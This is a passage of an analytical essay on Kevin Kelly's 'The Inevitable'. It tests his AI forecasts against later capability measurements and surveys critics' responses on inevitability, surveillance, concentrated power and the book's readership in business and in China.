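Human intelligence could be near the limit, but the existence of a limit isn't evidence that we are close to it. Speed has a limit too, but light travels about 30 million times as fast as a sprinter. Kaura's list of biological handicaps gives some reason to think that human intelligence stopped growing for reasons that don't apply to machines. Even an AI that reasoned no better than a clever person would have a large advantage if it ran thousands of times faster.

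Kelly also denied that AI was racing towards any limit. He found no evidence that it was growing exponentially, by which he meant that it "doubles in power on some regular interval". The computing power and data going into AI were growing exponentially, but the results were not. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expected human-level AI by 2029, told him this was unsurprising because AI advances one level at a time, and each level takes exponentially more effort. In an earlier essay, *Why I Don't Worry About a Super AI*, Kelly had found the steady pace reassuring because it would give people decades to notice when AIs made bad decisions and reprogram them.

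METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has since made the kind of measurement he was looking for. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), its researchers timed skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, then found the task length at which each model succeeded half the time. That length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and for the best model of early 2025 it was about an hour. Three more doublings, or 21 months, would bring that to a working day, and in late 2026 models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

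This is exponential growth by Kelly's definition, if task length counts as power. A sceptic could object that a task twice as long may take only slightly more ability, in which case each doubling is one equal step, like Kurzweil's levels. Kelly was right that intelligence has no agreed unit, and without one we can't say definitively whether it grows exponentially. The comfort he took from the pace is harder to defend, because employers and regulators care what AI can do, and that went from an hour's work to a day's work in under two years.

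The pace may also be increasing. METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) used OpenAI's figures on how badly its models predict text they haven't seen. The error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

### Intelligence alone doesn't solve problems

Kelly uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that more intelligence is enough to produce rapid progress, which he considers a fallacy. Nobody can work out how a cell ages just by reading every existing paper, because the papers don't contain enough data. Researchers have to do more experiments, and more intelligence doesn't make cells grow faster. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still need a particle collider. Computer simulations can't remove the delay either, because they run faster than the real thing only by leaving something out, and researchers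 then have to check them against the real thing.

Suppose, to use invented figures, that developing a drug takes ten years, two of them spent thinking and eight on experiments and trials. An AI that did all the thinking instantly would still leave eight years, so progress would be only 1.25 times as fast. If it also chose its experiments well enough to need half as many, the total would fall to four years. Kelly expects AI to speed up science significantly, but he objects to the idea that discoveries will arrive within days of the first very smart machine.

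Mathematics is different because almost all the work is thinking. Neither the invariant subspace proof nor OpenAI's result on multiplying large grids of numbers needed a laboratory. Decades of human effort had lowered from 3 to about 2.37 the exponent that measures how fast the work grows with the size of the grids. According to Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026), the AI-generated proof established that the exponent is exactly 2.25, when many researchers had expected 2. Kelly took his 2017 examples from biology and physics, and thinkism is a much smaller mistake in fields where a computer can check the answer.

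An intelligence explosion depends most on whether AI research is more like medicine or mathematics. Kelly argued that inventing new minds takes experiments, data, and trial and error as well as thinking. He was right, but researchers run most of those experiments on computers, so they wait for chips and money rather than for cells to grow.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, October 2026) tested this directly by asking two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that neither had seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models, which already knew about the method, did better but didn't fully solve the task. This supports Kelly's doubts about self-improving AI, though not quite for his reason. The models could run experiments and still fell far short, so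 at least part of what they lacked was the ability to come up with good ideas and test them well, which better models might have.

Kelly had imagined another way for self-improvement to stall in *The Landscape of Possible Intelligences*, a post on The Technium. Like Collins's landscape of technologies, Kelly's landscape of minds has many peaks, and a mind at the top of one may have no way across to a higher one. But the post also describes a way around this, which came out of Kelly's conversations with the historian George Dyson. A mind that can't design a greater mind may still be able to build a platform on which one emerges. LLMs came about in much this way, since engineers set up the training without designing the abilities that result. If people could build LLMs without understanding intelligence, AIs may be able to build greater minds without understanding it either.

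In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, but argue that its effects will come only as fast as people and organisations change. Kelly's essay hardly touches on this cause of delay. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. If they are right, the mathematical proofs are a poor guide to how soon AI will transform a hospital or a government department.

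### Kelly's position in autumn 2026

Kelly still rejects the singularity as most people in the AI industry describe it. In an interview reported in Gilman's (2026) *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition*, he said that a singularity is visible only in retrospect. He gave the example of language, which no one in prehistory announced was about to reorganise society. He also argued that every point on an exponential curve looks like the moment before take-off, so the AI singularity will always seem about to happen. He found it "kind of silly" that people expect AI either to make us immortal or to kill us all, with nothing in between.

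The remark about the curve is correct, but if nobody inside a singularity can recognise it, the fact that life feels normal is no evidence that we aren't in one. Many of the people Kelly is describing do believe in something in between. Gilman's example of their alarm is Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and put the chance of human extinction this decade above 10%. That figure is terrifying, but it can still leave most of the probability for other outcomes.

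Kelly has become less certain about intelligence itself. In *Without a theory of intelligence* (August 2026), he writes that we don't know whether it has one dimension or many. Nine years earlier, the first of his five claims was that it has many. He doesn't know where the limits are either, and says today's LLMs could be at 1% of what their chips can physically support or at 90%. He hopes scientists will find a theory to settle such questions, much as the theory of heat helped engineers build better steam engines. He still expects thousands of new kinds of minds.

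Kelly's October essay explains how many kinds of minds might come about even though a few companies now run the most powerful models. He estimates that the cost of a given level of AI ability halves every six or seven months. Over ten years, that would be 17 to 20 halvings, which would cut the cost of a $100 million training run to between $100 and $700. Anyone could then train an AI on their own life and work. Kelly says he would much prefer a billion AIs running the world to three or four.

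Kelly recognises that a billion people owning AI would not by itself produce a billion kinds of mind. In *New Units of Knowledge* (November 2026), he warns that "cheap variation is not the same as valuable difference". He expects the valuable differences to come from specialisation, and argues that no AI will ever be as smart as all AIs together. *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, 2026) similarly suggests that artificial general intelligence may arrive as societies of agents that can do more together than any one model.

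However, a society of agents can consist of thousands of copies of the same model with different instructions, in which case it contains only one kind of mind. It could also be better than people at practically everything that matters. Kelly would call this society a hive mind, which is on his list, while the people he disagrees with would call it a superintelligence.

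## How readers and critics received the book

Viking published *The Inevitable* in the United States on 7 June 2016. The book became a *New York Times* bestseller, according to Viking's parent company, Penguin Random House (2016). Kelly's page for the book lists translations into 16 languages and more than 50 interviews from 2016.

He also presented the book twice that year for the Long Now Foundation in San Francisco. He gave the first talk, *The Inevitable*, on publication day at The Interval, the foundation's bar, and the second, a seminar called *The Next 30 Digital Years*, at the Herbst Theatre on 14 July. Stewart Brand (2016), who founded the *Whole Earth Catalog* and co-founded Long Now, summarized the seminar under the same title. Besides the forecasts about AI, he stressed Kelly's predictions that virtual and augmented reality would be the next platform after smartphones and that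 people would put up with constant tracking because "vanity trumps privacy".

### Whether the forecasts were sound

Most reviewers found Kelly's forecasts believable but his certainty hard to justify. The reviewer for *Kirkus Reviews* thought that his arguments "ring true" but that he had broken his own rule. Kelly warns against assuming that the future will be an improved version of the present, the reviewer wrote, and then extends the trends of 2016. Futurists usually go wrong by making this assumption. Thirty years earlier, informed people had expected the internet to become 5,000 television channels, and few saw that the viewers would make the content.

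Bhaskar Chakravorti, reviewing *The Inevitable* in the New York Journal of Books, thought that after almost 25 years of watching technology, Kelly should have resisted announcing a single "official" future. He called Kelly either "supremely clairvoyant or supremely cavalier". Kelly describes digital life as liquid, but Chakravorti found it less smooth, because people take up new technology unevenly and fit it into lives that change slowly. He still ended the review warmly, and he recognised every force in the book except the last, "beginning", in what was already happening.

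Other readers also found the book familiar. In his notes on *The Inevitable*, the entrepreneur Derek Sivers rated it seven out of ten, finding half of it inspiring and half of it obvious. But readers' recognition of a trend that has already started is no evidence that it will continue for thirty years.

Kelly answers by distinguishing technology's direction from its form, and so claims less than the book's title suggests. Jay Ogilvy, in a 2017 column for the forecasting company Stratfor, quotes the passage in which Kelly defines "inevitable". Kelly says he doesn't mean the strong version, in which rerunning history from the start would always produce teenagers tweeting every five minutes in 2016. In Smithsonian Magazine's *Wired Founder Kevin Kelly On the Technologies That Will Dominate Our Future*, he compared technology to rain falling in a valley, where nobody can predict the path of one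 drop but all the water runs downhill.

This is a fair reply to Chakravorti, since many different futures can lie in one direction. It doesn't answer Kirkus, because Kelly still has to know what that direction is. In another passage that Ogilvy quotes, Kelly sets only one condition, saying the move from owning things to accessing them is inevitable "as long as" communication and computing keep getting cheaper.

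Virtual reality shows that a low price may not be enough to make people want a technology. *Resistance is Futile* (2017), a review that also ran in the engineering magazine *IEEE Micro*, explains Kelly's reasoning. Headsets had hardly become more capable in nearly 30 years, but smartphones had made screens and motion sensors so cheap that a convincing headset no longer cost a fortune. Kelly was right that the parts had become cheap. His forecast still has twenty years to run, but ten years on, most people don't own a headset and the smartphone has no successor.

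Dylan Tweney's *A future we may not want* covers the July seminar, not the book. The talk disappointed Tweney because he admired *What Technology Wants* for its ambition and research. It seemed to him to extend the most obvious trends in the technology industry and ignore everything outside it. He said it left out global warming, the loss of species, changes in energy generation, robotic manufacturing, and the political anger that follows when wealth collects in fewer hands. He thought any of these could upset a tendency that looked inevitable from Silicon Valley.

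### Whether "inevitable" leaves room for choice

David Nye had worried that Kelly's earlier book would make regulation seem pointless, and the new book's title raised the same concern. Tom Abeles, a consultant in Minneapolis, reviewed an advance copy in Foresight International's *Is Resistance Futile?*. His title refers to the Borg, the cyborgs in *Star Trek* who absorb every people they meet. Abeles recalled that Kelly had been central to the appropriate technology movement around the *Whole Earth Catalog*, which wanted technology to serve people's needs. He thought Kelly had since changed sides. The book describes a life of constant upgrades in which everyone remains a beginner. Abeles compared this to an addiction and Kelly's advice to prescribing a larger dose.

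Abeles also objected that Kelly hardly looks beyond Silicon Valley. He cited Bali, where farmers had shared irrigation water through a network of temples for more than 1,000 years until well-meaning agricultural experts disrupted this system. The newer technology was not an improvement there, and accepting it was a mistake.

A friendlier article, published in Newsweek in June 2016, shows some of the resignation that Abeles feared. It said that Kelly took great pains to make tracking and lost careers seem a net positive, and that this might be healthy "since it's coming no matter what". Someone who believes that tracking is coming regardless has little reason to argue about it, though one journalist's remark doesn't prove that the book had this effect on readers in general.

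Kelly told Smithsonian Magazine, much as he had told Edge, that people can steer a technology only if they embrace it, and that prohibition "doesn't work". He said people still had to decide, for example, whether the internet would be open or closed, and neutral or not. The first death in a self-driving car had happened recently, and he expected calls for a ban from people who forgot that human drivers kill about a million people a year.

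If "embrace" means expecting a technology early enough to prepare for it, Kelly has a good answer to Abeles, because a government that expects self-driving cars can write the rules before they arrive. But Kelly also said that people can make such changes only by using the technology, which is much less convincing. Using a social network gives a person almost no say in how it tracks its users, while legislators and courts have more say whether or not they use it.

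Kelly's claim about prohibition is too broad. One country after another banned leaded petrol, and the last stopped selling it for cars in 2021. Kelly could reply that the lead was a detail and that the general trend towards more driving continued, but he also says people should choose the details, and a ban is one way to do that. Similarly, in October 2023 California suspended the permits of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, after one of its self-driving cars dragged a pedestrian, and General Motors later gave up the business. Cruise's rival Waymo kept expanding. The technology survived, as Kelly would have predicted, but the suspension helped decide which company provided it.

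Tweney complained that Kelly gave people no way to judge whether the future he described was good, and neither meaning of "embrace" resolves that complaint. Someone who dislikes the details of tracking can follow Kelly's advice and work for better ones, but a person who objects to the direction and wants less tracking can only choose among different kinds of it.

### Surveillance and concentrated power

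Publishers Weekly's 2016 review of *The Inevitable* made the most general complaint about the book's treatment of harm. The reviewer wrote that Kelly admits bad actors are as inevitable as the technology but passes over the specific downsides, leaving readers poorly equipped to embrace the changes thoughtfully.

This criticism is somewhat unfair when it comes to tracking. *Resistance is Futile* recounts how Kelly contrasts two kinds of surveillance. In the Big Brother kind, the watchers know everything about you and you know little about them. In the small-town kind, which Kelly prefers, you also know who is watching you and roughly what they will do with what they learn. He also imagines a slider with privacy at one end and personal treatment at the other, since a company that knows nothing about you can offer you only a generic service. The reviewer highly recommended the book but found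 this future "a little ominous", partly because Kelly expects the records to grow until only machines can make sense of them.

Kelly expects most people to choose openness over privacy. He writes that "at every juncture that offers a choice" people have on average tilted towards sharing more. But people rarely had much of a choice, because the services usually tracked them by default. Since 2021, iPhone apps have needed users' permission to track them across other companies' apps and websites, and most people have refused. Facebook's parent company, Meta, estimated that the change would cost it about $10 billion in 2022. Users lose almost nothing by refusing, so this doesn't show that they would give up a service they like for privacy, but it does suggest that Kelly mistook the default setting for a preference.

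Kelly's small town also needs rules that he doesn't supply. Using a company's product more doesn't force the company to tell people what it has recorded about them. Since 2018, a European regulation has given people the right to demand a copy of their data, which brings Europe a little closer to the small town.

The *IEEE Micro* reviewer also worried that groups who see only what agrees with them will stop listening to one another, and found no answer to this in the book. Kelly defends filters by arguing that they won't make people all alike, because personalisation works by finding what is distinctive about each person. But people could remain distinct individuals and still belong to groups that no longer share any facts.

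Kelly was also confident that screens would weaken propaganda, reasoning that a correction travels as fast as a falsehood. He cited Wikipedia, where anyone can remove an error with a click. A correction on Wikipedia replaces the error for everyone who opens the page afterwards, but on a social network it is a separate post, which many people who saw the error never see.

Concentrated power is harder for Kelly to dismiss, because he predicted it. He expected two or three companies to dominate AI, and Ogilvy inferred that their geopolitical power would rival that of nations. Tweney made a similar argument about the shift from owning to accessing. Kelly liked to point out that Uber owns no cars and Airbnb no property. Tweney replied that such companies care a great deal about owning the marketplace, and that their customers own less, the companies control more, and small competitors have no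 chance. At the seminar Kelly and Brand discussed whether a sharing economy might be replacing capitalism, which Tweney called "hopelessly clueless".

Chakravorti thought the trend from buying to renting might reverse, because owners could raise their rents until customers went back to buying. Suppose, with invented figures, that owning a car costs $600 a month plus $2 a trip, while a hired car costs $14 a trip. Owning is then cheaper for anyone who makes more than 600 / (14 − 2) = 50 trips a month. If the hire company raises its price to $22, the threshold falls to 30 trips, so people who make between 30 and 50 would save money by buying a car. The option to buy limits what the company can charge, but only while somebody still sells cars. Adobe has offered new versions of Photoshop only by subscription since 2013, so a customer who dislikes the subscription price has to keep using an old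 version or switch to another program.

Kelly's general reply to worries about harm is that his idea of protopia already allows for new problems. He told Smithsonian Magazine that "every single technology will bite back", that total tracking could be very scary, and that the solutions would be further technologies. This is plausible for some harms. Encryption, for instance, protects messages that networks made easy to intercept. But a company that profits from controlling a market has no reason to adopt a technology that would loosen its control, and nothing Kelly proposes gives anyone else the power to force it to.

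When someone at the July seminar asked Kelly what worried him, he said cyberwar. According to Brand, he wondered whether it was acceptable to take out an adversary's banking system, and said that there were no rules and that disasters might have to happen before there were any. Governments had endorsed some voluntary rules at the United Nations in 2015, but nobody enforces them. Kelly thought the world now needed a world government and had "no idea how to do that". The worry is serious, but his critics had a different one. Tweney feared what companies would do if everything went as Kelly predicted, whereas governments wage cyberwar on one another. Kelly's answer is also hard to reconcile with his advice on steering, because governments have been using these weapons for years and, by his own account, that hasn't led them to agree on limits.

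### Later readers, in business and in China

The book found much of its lasting audience in business. Penguin Random House's page for *The Inevitable* quotes the journalist James Surowiecki, who included it among the best business books of 2017 in the magazine *strategy+business*. He valued it more for showing where to innovate than how. Readers of the Japanese *Harvard Business Review* voted it the third-best business book, according to Kelly's page. Business readers can benefit from the book even if its critics are right, since an investor needs to know which way an industry is moving and can leave it to others to decide whether it should move that way.

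Kelly was already famous in China. Introducing an interview with him, Socrates (2016), in *Kevin Kelly on The Inevitable*, mentioned his "near-cult following" there. According to Asterisk's *How does the paideía of the Chinese tech elite differ*, Zhang Xiaolong, who created the messaging app WeChat, made Kelly required reading at its owner, Tencent, and product managers carried copies of *Out of Control* "like scripture". The books Zhang endorsed were *Out of Control* and *What Technology Wants*, so *The Inevitable* benefited from an existing following.

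The Chinese edition came out months before the American one. A reader on the review site Douban posted notes on the book, *《必然》凯文凯利* (2016), under the heading of the fourth week of 2016. The reader's first note was that AI would help people define what it is to be human. A comment on getAbstract's *The Inevitable* attributes the early release to Luogic Thinking, a Chinese media business with six million followers, which sold the book exclusively through its WeChat account. The comment is only one reader's claim, but it fits the date of the Douban notes.

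Kelly has described forecasting more modestly than the book's title suggests. In *Predicting the Present*, posted in September 2026, he looks back at quotations, mostly about the future, from the first five years of *Wired*. He concludes that they reveal more about what people were thinking at the time than about what came afterwards, and that the best came from people who saw their own time accurately. He says he tries to remember that "we are really just predicting the present".

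This answers Kirkus better than anything Kelly said in 2016. The people who expected 5,000 television channels had misread the 1980s as well as the future, because users of the WELL, an online service Kelly helped launch in 1985, were already writing for one another. But many other things were also happening in 1985, and even someone who saw them all clearly could not have known from that which ones would grow. In 2016 Kelly saw correctly that companies had begun to sell AI as a service and that virtual reality headsets had become cheap. He expected both to transform daily life, but so far AI has spread much further than the headsets.
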